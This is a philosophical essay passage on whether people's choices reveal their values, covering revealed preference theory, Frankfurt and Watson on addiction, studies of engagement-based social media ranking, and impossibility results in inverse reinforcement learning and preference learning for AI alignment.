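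In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen had already attacked the assumption that people choose whatever serves them best. He told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first boy protests that this is unfair. The second asks which he would have taken, and he says the small one, of course. The second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, because the small one is what he has got.

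By the rules of revealed preference, the second boy has a point. Sen explained the flaw in it by distinguishing two motives, *sympathy* and *commitment*. If the first boy would have taken the small apple from sympathy, because the other's pleasure pleases him, he should be content with the outcome. His annoyance suggests commitment instead. A person acts from commitment when she chooses something she believes will leave her worse off than another available option, for instance because she thinks fairness requires it. Anyone who infers her welfare from her choices will then be wrong.

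Hausman accepts that people make such choices but denies that they choose against their preferences. In his account, a preference in economics is a *total* evaluation, which covers everything that influences the choice, including moral commitments, except beliefs and constraints. The first boy prefers taking the small apple to taking the large one, but he doesn't have a preference for being left with the small one after someone else has taken the large one.

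This keeps preference and choice together and may be the tidiest solution for economists, but it is less helpful to anyone looking for values. Commitments are among the clearest examples of values in the sense used here, since people act on them to their own disadvantage. A total evaluation mixes them with everything else, and Hausman allows that parts of it may rest "on mere whim". A boy would take the small apple whether he wanted to be fair, wanted to look generous or disliked large apples. His total ranking would be the same in each case, but only fairness is a value that most parents would want another child to copy.

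### Two defences that claim less

The theory's defenders mostly answer these objections by narrowing what they claim. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) responded to colleagues who had begun to use brain scans and psychological tests. They argued that economists build models to explain choices, so other kinds of evidence can neither confirm nor refute a model. In their view, economists can use data on further choices to decide between models that predict different choices, and have no reason to care which model is right when the predictions are the same. They still thought psychology could be useful to economists, as the economics blog Noahpinion pointed out in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015).

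For some purposes this is a sound policy. A supermarket that wants to know how many more apples it will sell at a lower price can usually ignore why people eat apples. But the policy works because it makes no claims about minds. Someone who adopts it cannot also say that shoppers' choices reveal what they consider good, which is the claim step 2 requires.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2021) concedes more about belief. Thoma accepts that economists must know something about a person's mind to say what options the person is choosing between, and calls this a *limited mentalism*. She still defines preference itself by behaviour. In her example, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. The economist should describe the option as Sam understood it, which avoids attributing to Sam a preference for eating wasabi by the spoonful.

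Beck sets out two conditions that Thoma places on descriptions. A description must fit what the person believes about her options, as long as those beliefs do not contradict one another. It must also include any feature she perceives that affects her choices, meaning that in some situation she would choose differently if she believed the feature were absent. In the fruit bowl example, the second condition allows "the last apple", because the guest would choose differently if she thought there were more. It excludes "an apple on Tuesday" unless the day changes what she picks. This improves considerably on free redescription, because the economist can no longer invent a distinction just to rescue the theory.

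Beck doubts that defining preferences by behaviour keeps motives out. He argues that the features that would change a person's choice are the features her preferences respond to, so an economist who looks for them is looking for information about what moves her, whatever the economist calls it. This objection seems at least partly right, since an economist needs some reason to expect, before observing the choices, that a feature will matter.

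Thoma's condition suggests how an observer might manage without being told about manners. The observer would need a record of the guest with one apple, with several, and on different days of the week, and could then work out that the number of apples matters and the day does not. Beck discusses another of Thoma's examples, a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but tea before an important meeting, to calm her nerves. An observer who saw her only on ordinary mornings would conclude that she prefers coffee, which would fit every observation but be wrong on the day of her next important meeting. A machine that had learned from the same mornings would make the same mistake and bring her coffee that day.

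### From shopping baskets to chatbots

Researchers in AI *alignment*, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, took over much of this approach. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, trace the field's use of preferences to revealed preference theory. Their main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method of post-training. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick one. Engineers then train a second model to give each answer a score *r*, typically so that the probability of a rater picking answer A over answer B is

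e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

If raters pick A three times out of four, the two scores should differ by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Unlike Samuelson's condition, the formula allows raters to contradict themselves sometimes. But an answer's score does not depend on the alternatives, so the polite guest's choices would not fit this formula either.

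To find out what alignment researchers mean by "values", Smart and colleagues started from four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They ranked these by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines value and whether it treats values as preferences or as principles.

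They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, although 90 per cent treated them as measurable. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent of the papers, while 9 per cent started from principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87 per cent, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they referred to.

The sampling probably raised some of these figures. All four starting papers helped establish training on human preferences, so the papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues find the figure for utility maximisation unsurprising, because utility maximisation is built into the method. The sample also stops in 2024.

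The readers gave the same answer on whether a paper defines value 75 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, but the 79 per cent is still less reliable than it looks. The readers agreed more on preferences against principles, at 86 per cent with a kappa of 0.47.

Smart and colleagues also object that economic theory assumes people are entirely self-interested. Some economists' models do assume this, but the consistency conditions do not, because they restrict only the form of a ranking and not its content. As Hausman observes, people who consistently sought pain and suffering for themselves could satisfy the conditions, and so could a saint. Sotala's complaint about missing reasons is stronger, and some researchers have proposed replacing preferences altogether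 as the target of alignment.

A rater's pick also differs from a shopper's purchase because the shopper has to eat the apples, whereas the rater judges an answer meant for somebody else, often by a company's written criteria. OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, one of the four starting papers, describes the result as alignment to the *stated* preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. If one rater prefers answer A to answer B because it is more honest and she thinks honesty matters, and another prefers it because it is shorter, the training data records the same preference for both, although only the first rater applied a principle.

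## The unwilling addict and the social media feed: whether people value what they choose

Like the driver who resents her habit of braking for pedestrians, people often keep doing something on purpose while wishing they didn't. According to step 3, the value that an observer finds in someone's behaviour is the person's own. But even if the observer has correctly worked out what the behaviour aims at, the person may not think the aim is good. Philosophers have often used drug addiction to explain how that can be.

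### Two addicts with the same habit

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two men addicted to the same drug. They have the same physical dependence, and both always give in to the craving. One, whom Frankfurt calls the *unwilling addict*, hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, without success. The other, a *wanton*, may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants this craving to move him to act.

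Frankfurt explained the difference by distinguishing two orders of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving himself, to understand his patients, without any wish to take the drug. The unwilling addict has a stronger kind of second-order desire, which Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*. He wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. The wanton addict may also have some desire to abstain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

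Suppose an observer equates conduct with values and has a record of what the two men buy and take. She would conclude that both value the drug more than their money and their health. The unwilling addict would reject this description. The wanton addict would have no opinion, because he has never asked whether the drug is worth wanting. Later in the essay Frankfurt adds a willing addict, who is pleased with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. The observer's conclusion is right only about him, though her records of all three men could be identical.

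### What Watson changed

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, agreed that some desires are more truly a person's own than others, but he thought Frankfurt had explained this badly. Watson argued that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If a man can be indifferent to which of his cravings wins, he can also be indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins, and adding a third order only moves the problem up a level. Frankfurt had answered that someone can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson considered this arbitrary because it rules out the next question without answering it.

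In Watson's alternative, people deciding how to act usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires they prefer. Their answer then leads them to want to be moved by one desire rather than another. He therefore distinguished a person's *valuational system*, the considerations that produce judgements about what to do, from the *motivational system*, the considerations that actually move the person. The two overlap a great deal but can differ, as they do in his example of the losing squash player.

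Watson described a person's values as the principles and ends that the person would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. He admitted that few people have worked out anything so coherent, but his definition is close to the one used here. It also implies that people can behave alike because of opposite values, which Frankfurt's example of the addicts does not show. Watson imagines a celibate who thinks sex is good but gives it up for something he considers better, and another man who believes his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. If both abstain, an observer would conclude that neither values sex, although the celibate regards giving it up as a real loss.

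Alien motives can come from upbringing as well as from the body. A man brought up to think divorce is always wrong may still shrink from it after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. An observer who saw him stay would conclude that he values marriage. Watson points out that people often express such attitudes in moral language and feel guilty when they go against them, so the man might even call divorce wicked. His words, like his conduct, could express a value he was raised with but no longer accepts.

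*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* contains the objection that Watson, in *Free Agency*, gives no criteria for holding one set of values rather than another, so he only moves the regress from desires to values. This matters if the values are supposed to be rational, but it matters less to step 3, which requires only that they belong to the person.

Watson himself raised a different and more damaging worry when he introduced the collection seven years later. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions citizens to enjoy the lives it has assigned them, and they might want to have exactly the desires they do. They would then pass Frankfurt's test. Watson conceded that his own account had the same difficulty, since someone else may have instilled even a person's sincere approval.

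### Potato chips and sour grapes

Most people are not addicts, but nearly everyone has acted against their own better judgement when they could have done otherwise. Philosophers call this *weakness of will*. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who has eaten almost a whole bowl of potato chips. If she had decided to stop halfway but carried on anyway, that would be weakness of will. A host who equates conduct with values would conclude that she wants more chips and refill the bowl, though she may be hoping he will move it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad instead, the same conclusion would probably have been right.

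The guest sees something good in the chips, unlike the squash player, who sees nothing good in the injury. She wants the next chip more than she thinks it is worth. She also differs from the unwilling addict, because she could have stopped. Watson acknowledged that his distinction between valuing and wanting does not explain this difference between weakness and compulsion. The host cannot tell from an empty bowl whether the guest was weak or compelled.

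In both cases the observer could correct the mistake by asking. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster was interested in people who would sincerely give the wrong answer. He named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an *adaptive preference*, one that a person unknowingly forms to fit what is available. An observer who saw the fox walk past the grapes would conclude that he does not want them, and the fox would say the same if asked.

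If someone lowered the branch and the fox ate the grapes, the observer would learn that the fox's indifference had depended on the height of the branch, and would have good reason to doubt that he had ever judged the grapes on their merits. But adjusting to circumstances is not always self-deception. Elster distinguished the fox from people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, and such people may endorse the result completely. Real cases are also harder to settle than the fable, because the option a person claims not to want often never becomes available.

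### How closely behaviour follows stated values

These examples show that step 3 can fail. To find out how often it does, psychologists have compared the values people say they hold with what they do. In the three studies of common, recurrent behaviours reported in *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003), stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

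Most people would surely want a machine to learn benevolence, which Schwartz's theory defines as concern for the people one is close to. People who care little about their relatives may still visit them at holidays because everyone expects it, so the weak relation between benevolence and behaviour does not imply that benevolent people behave unkindly. Visits made for that reason are no better evidence of what people value than braking by drivers who fear a fine.

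Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). The users stated how much they cared about 19 values from a newer version of Schwartz's theory, and a browser extension collected the posts available to them. The researchers trained a language model on human judgements to label the values each post expressed. They then compared each user's ranking of the values with the ranking in various sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

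| Posts compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts the user follows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by X's ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |

(The figure for followed accounts is the average for all users, because the parties did not differ.)

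People tend to follow, like and repost what matches their values, though the correlations are modest. Replies show almost no match. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply in order to argue. Such a reply may express a value by opposing the post, so an observer could get the value's direction wrong, as with Augustine's pears. Only 6.8 per cent of the recorded reactions were replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers think this could explain why the ranking promotes posts at odds with users' values. When a user argues with a post, the software treats the reply as interest and shows the user more such posts.

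They also say nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. The data on individual reactions cover only 961 reactions from 149 people, so the figures for replies are based on very few events. In a repeat of the study, the match between the ranking and users' values was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive (0.04) for Republicans.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Twitter's software predicted whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes, among other reactions, and ranked tweets accordingly. In effect, the company treated each reaction as a revealed preference for more of the same. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, asked people about the individual tweets that this ranking had picked for them.

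In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online tasks. For each user they collected the first ten tweets the ranked timeline would have shown, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The second set served as a baseline because it reflected whom the user had chosen to follow but not the ranking. Users then read all the tweets in random order without knowing which set each came from. They answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

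The researchers reported differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings of the baseline tweets varied. Ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than baseline tweets and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's or the author's political opponents. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Ranked political tweets also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17.

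Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the others, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the other political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks their timeline. For political tweets, then, the ranking seems to have matched what people react to better than what they say they want.

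The effect on stated wishes is small, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the algorithm showed people things they didn't want. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey, and rating about twenty tweets one after another differs from scrolling past them. The evidence about time spent comes from other users and covers all kinds of tweets, so it does not show that anyone in this study lingered over a particular tweet they would rather not have seen.

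### How a longer visit can be a worse one

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this might happen even at a company that only wanted to please its users. In the model, a user has an impulsive self that reacts only to the item on the screen and a forward-looking self that decides whether to open the app. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the *moreishness* of the content.

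For a while the forward-looking self enjoys the visit too. An item is worth *v* to her on average, and after each one there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. Every item also costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once she has had enough she gets nothing from further items, but she leaves only when one comes up that does not appeal to her impulsive self. On average the enjoyable part of the visit lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items and the rest lasts *p*/(1 − *p*). If she visits at all, this gives:

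expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

With invented figures of *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, and nothing that appeals to the impulsive self (*p* = 0), an average visit lasts 10 items and its benefit is 5. The company then changes the content, and visits lengthen to 14 items. The change may have made the content more interesting to the forward-looking self, raising *q* to about 0.93, in which case the benefit rises to 7. Or it may have made the content more appealing to the impulsive self, raising *p* to 0.8, in which case the benefit falls to 1. If the company sees only the length of visits, it cannot distinguish these cases and would conclude in both that its users are happier.

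If the company keeps making the content more moreish, visits reach 15 items when *p* is 5/6, and the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the forward-looking self stops opening the app, so engagement rises steadily and then drops to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to an addict going "cold turkey".

The model offers a plausible explanation of the Twitter results. If angry political tweets are moreish, people will stay on Twitter for them and still say they would rather not see them. The slight overall preference for ranked tweets also fits the model, because Kleinberg and colleagues consider content that is both more moreish and more valuable. Making such content more engaging helps the user up to a point. But Milli and colleagues did not measure moreishness, so their results are consistent with the model but don't confirm it.

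Kleinberg and colleagues also take a side on step 3, since their model openly treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This seems right for the potato chips, but restraint does not always reflect a person's values. Watson mentions people who keep the inhibitions of a puritan upbringing although they have concluded that sexual pleasure is worth pursuing. If such a person gives in to desire, he acts in line with his judgement and disowns his earlier hesitation.

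### Entering the clinic and deleting the app

A defender of step 3 could object that the observers in these examples saw too little of people's behaviour. The unwilling addict also tries to give up the drug, and may one day enter a clinic. The user who regrets her evenings deletes the app or sets a time limit. These actions are behaviour too, so an observer with a fuller record could discover what people endorse. Even answering a survey is behaviour of a kind. The study of X supports this reply to some extent, since the accounts people chose to follow matched their stated values much better than did the posts they replied to.

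Watson accepts part of the reply. If someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, Watson would take that as evidence that the person did not hold it. A man who tells everyone he wants to quit smoking but has never thrown away a packet may just like saying so. People have an obvious reason to flatter themselves when asked about their values, which is partly why economists traditionally trust choices over statements.

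Milli and colleagues provide some evidence on whether users flatter themselves when they say what they want to see. They re-ranked each user's tweets by how much the user said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry and contained less political hostility than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction was in hostility towards the user's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. If the users had answered only to look tolerant, they would presumably have rejected insults to their opponents too. Perhaps they weren't ashamed of enjoying those insults, in which case their answers were honest and their values less attractive than a critic of social media might have hoped.

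Fuller records therefore help, but they are ambiguous in the same way as thin ones. A man may enter a clinic because he rejects his addiction, or because a judge made him choose between treatment and prison. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about someone who puts a career before relationships, which looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Some people hate their habits but have given up fighting them, and even the fullest record of their conduct would contain no attempt to stop. Evidence of endorsement is also scarce in practice. Many platforms survey their users or offer a "show less" button, but they collect far fewer of these responses than clicks, and engagement still dominates the ranking.

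In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel set out what a person's choices can show about her welfare when those choices conflict. They separated the options from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation, such as when she decides, that may affect her choice but do not change what she gets. By their criterion, one option is better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

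Suppose that on Sunday a woman sets her phone to allow half an hour of social media on Monday night. At eleven on Monday she overrides the limit and scrolls for two hours. She has chosen each amount of time when she could have had the other, so the criterion does not rank them. But if she never accepts two hours with extra advertisements when she could have two hours without them, the criterion still ranks the version without them as better for her, and this requires no theory of her two selves.

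Anyone who concludes that the half-hour is better has to leave out her choice on Monday night. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence that a person misunderstood her options. She may have believed, for example, that she would look for only ten minutes. But if she knew it would be two hours, the case for leaving out that choice is that choices made from tiredness or craving should not count. As Edelman and colleagues argue, this kind of judgement comes from outside the theory of preference. A friend who thinks she is too hard on herself could leave out her choice on Sunday instead, and collecting more of her choices would not settle their disagreement. Engineers who train a machine on her scrolling but not on her settings also leave out Sunday's choice, whether or not they mean to.

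## The tea drinker: why one pattern of behaviour fits many sets of values

Without some view of when the woman thinks clearly, her friend could not say whether Sunday's choice or Monday's was the mistake. Anyone who works out what people want from what they do needs a view like that. In inverse reinforcement learning it has to be written as an equation, so step 2 can be tested mathematically. The test can use a simpler example than an addict or a social network, because even someone's daily choice between tea and coffee is hard to interpret.

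### A reward of zero

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally, always doing what earns the most reward in the long run, and they described every reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of these functions because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it makes all ways of behaving optimal. Under that function, the tea drinker earns the same reward for drinking the tea as for pouring it down the sink.

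Ng and Russell dealt with this by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero, which gives no margin. Some other ambiguities are harmless, such as doubling every reward, which doesn't change what is best. Others can be resolved by experiment. If she might be choosing tea only because the kettle is nearer than the coffee machine, the observer can move the kettle. But these remedies rely on the assumption that she always does what is best for her, and people don't always do that.

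### Tea on 88 mornings out of 100

Suppose she picks tea 88 per cent of the time. If she were an optimal tea lover she would never pick coffee, so researchers usually assume that people choose well but with some random error. In the standard *noisy-choice model*, also called *Boltzmann rationality*,

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔR)).

Here ΔR is how much more reward she gets from tea than from coffee, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero, she picks each drink half the time, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the better one. Engineers use this formula with β set to 1 to score chatbot answers from raters' picks.

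The observer knows P(tea) and wants ΔR. Rearranging gives βΔR = ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. That is all that her choices determine, and many pairs of numbers multiply to 2:

| β | ΔR | The person described |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Prefers tea and usually picks what she prefers |
| 0.1 | 20 | Loves tea but chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −2 | Prefers coffee and usually picks what she likes less |

The difference between the two tea lovers is fairly harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who assumes the wrong positive β still correctly ranks all the ways the tea drinker could behave. The difference would matter, though, to a host with one tea bag left and two guests who each pick tea 88 per cent of the time, because he could not tell which guest would mind more about going without.

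Their proof does not cover the perverse coffee lover, since it allows only positive values of β. More observations would not reveal that she prefers coffee, even if the observer added cocoa, juice and water to the menu and recorded every choice for a decade, because reversing the signs of β and of every reward leaves each probability unchanged.

People do sometimes act against their preferences, even if the perverse coffee lover is not a believable account of anyone's breakfast. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If she smokes on 88 mornings out of 100, her record looks just like the tea drinker's, but an observer who assumes that people mostly pick what they prefer will be wrong about her. To get her right, the observer has to know already that people tend to regret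 smoking.

### The theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalised the problem. It represents a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it. To make the task as easy as possible, the paper supposes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

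Their theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Someone could therefore claim that the tea drinker cares only about the number of pigeons in Trafalgar Square, but pursues this so badly that she ends up drinking tea.

Three splits are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them *degenerate*:

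- She is fully rational. Her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else, so even her occasional coffees are exactly what she wanted.
- She is fully anti-rational. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she unerringly picks the worst option.
- She is indifferent. Her reward is always zero, and her planner is just a list of what she does.

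Depending on which values it attributed to her, a machine that set out to help the tea drinker would keep her life exactly as it is, try to stop her doing anything she now does, or have no reason to do anything for her. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result showing that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

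They compare this problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what the tea drinker wants is itself a fact about her. But in both arguments, a conclusion about values needs a premise that observation does not supply.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Infinitely many curves pass through five points on a graph, but if the points lie on a straight line, most people will draw the line. We might hope to reject the pigeon theory and the degenerate splits for the same reason.

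Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that produces all of the tea drinker's behaviour is a million bits long. Running a planner on a reward function must reproduce that behaviour if the pair is to explain it, so the two together can't be much shorter than a million bits. Each degenerate split needs only those million bits and a brief instruction, such as "score 1 for whatever this program does", so all three degenerate splits are close to the shortest possible explanations.

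A sensible explanation is that she likes tea, and that some of her coffees were lapses and others were because she wanted a change. This explanation has to include which were which, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes information that her behaviour does not contain. If a learner halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit, just 20 extra bits would make the starting odds about a million to one against the sensible explanation.

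They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. Part of their evidence is that human error is intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to get such details right. They also note that people disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, and that individuals change their minds about it in response to arguments. If so, a sensible split contains facts about whoever makes it.

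A proof does exist for a reversed reward function. If you put a minus sign in front of the reward function in the sensible explanation, you can cancel it with another in the planner. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, like reversing a sign, have short programs, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This is a gap in the argument, but it is little help in practice, because designing a language that favours the sensible explanation would require already knowing that explanation.

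### Looking inside the player's head

If behaviour is not enough, an observer might do better by looking at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds cards that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he must hold the one hand that beats hers. Her call is rational in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites.

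The observer could settle the question if her thought process were visible, because it would show whether she was attending to the cards or to Bob's face. Gul and Pesendorfer thought brain scans were irrelevant to economists' models of choice, but here scans might be the best evidence available. They are hard to interpret, though, because neural activity has no labels, unlike a computer program, where a variable named "Bob's behaviour" probably means what its name suggests.

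Armstrong makes the same point in an informal version of the argument on the website LessWrong, using a machine whose full program is known. The machine presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. The same program fits three descriptions of what the switch did. It may have forced the machine to stop pursuing what it wanted, as brain surgery might. Or it may have freed the machine to do what it wanted all along, or changed what it wants.

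### The sandwich and the knife

People work out what others want all the time, and they are mostly right. A waiter who sees a customer pat her pockets and look at the door assumes she has forgotten her wallet, not that she wants to be embarrassed. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can do this. They conclude that, since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and cannot have learned these from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and think a machine that had them could learn the rest from data.

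A reader of Armstrong's post objected that a machine would need only a few obvious examples. That morning the reader had picked up a knife and made a sandwich with it instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to dismiss the theory that he is fully anti-rational, and that similar examples would dismiss most of the other absurd theories. Armstrong answered that any single theory is easy to dismiss, but that a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the true one. He said that by the time someone had added enough examples to exclude them all, they would have written the true theory by hand.

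The reader's example already assumes that people do not want to be stabbed, which is an assumption about values, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. But he was right that the theorem does not establish how much we must assume. For the tea drinker, we can recover which drink she prefers by assuming only that β is positive. Neither he nor Armstrong had worked out a list of the assumptions needed for a whole human life, so they still disagreed only about how much they expected it to include.

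### Modelling temptation

Evans and colleagues tried to make some of the assumptions explicit by building a model of people who may have false beliefs and who give too much weight to immediate rewards. In one version of this bias, called *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. A person like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow feels like $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100, because it is now available immediately.

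Evans and colleagues applied the model to a simulated person in a small town with a vegetarian café and a chain of donut shops. Over three trips the person ate donuts twice and went to the café once. On the café trip the person took a longer route that avoided passing a donut shop, as someone who expected to give in to temptation might. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person really preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts, as a simple count of the choices would suggest, and had to treat the café trip as random error.

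When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so they may have been evenly divided. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard because they had nothing better, so agreement could show at most that the model makes the same assumptions as people. The theorem still applies, because someone had to decide that the list of possible errors includes temptation but not a perverse love of bad food.

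*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives a more surprising reason for optimism. It concerns yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to admit a patient who may or may not be ill. An observer wants to know how the doctor weighs one kind of mistake against the other. The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes this easier to learn, and that under certain conditions the observer can identify the trade-off exactly even if the doctor's decisions are not optimal. The proof is compatible with the theorem because these conditions limit how the doctor can go wrong.

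### Inferring values from other values

Even an observer who interpreted every choice correctly would learn what a person values only in the situations that person had faced. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalization problem*. For example, he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. The problem is most serious for capable machines, which could create situations that nobody has faced.

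De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and a scorpion would threaten that. In De Font-Reaulx's formula, an outcome's value to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. If Miriam values catching flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, being vaccinated is worth −5 − (−15), or 10, to her. An observer who knew only that she had had the injection might conclude that she likes injections.

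This is much better than a bare list of rewards, which can't show that Miriam wants one thing for the sake of another. De Font-Reaulx also uses it to deny that human values are irreducibly complex, a claim that Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture partly relies on. If a few basic values generate the rest, the reward function could be fairly short. But the biases would still need describing, and no reward function is shorter than the indifferent split's, which is simply zero.

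The formula also doesn't rule out reversed signs. If Miriam valued flu at +100, the same calculation would make vaccination worth −10, and a planner that always picked the worse option would still send her to the clinic. Reversing every value in a system leaves it just as coherent. De Font-Reaulx's method would extend an inverted reading of someone's values to new cases as well as it extends a correct one.

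### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Some assumptions are unavoidable and none will be perfectly accurate, so it matters a lot whether small errors in them cause only small mistakes. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that an observer who assumes people are perfectly optimal has no protection against being wrong but, encouragingly, one who uses the noisy-choice model has a good deal. If the person takes the best action more often than any other in each situation, the inferred reward function will recommend the right actions, however odd her mistakes are otherwise. This result applies to the tea drinker but not to the smoker, who takes the worse action most of the time.

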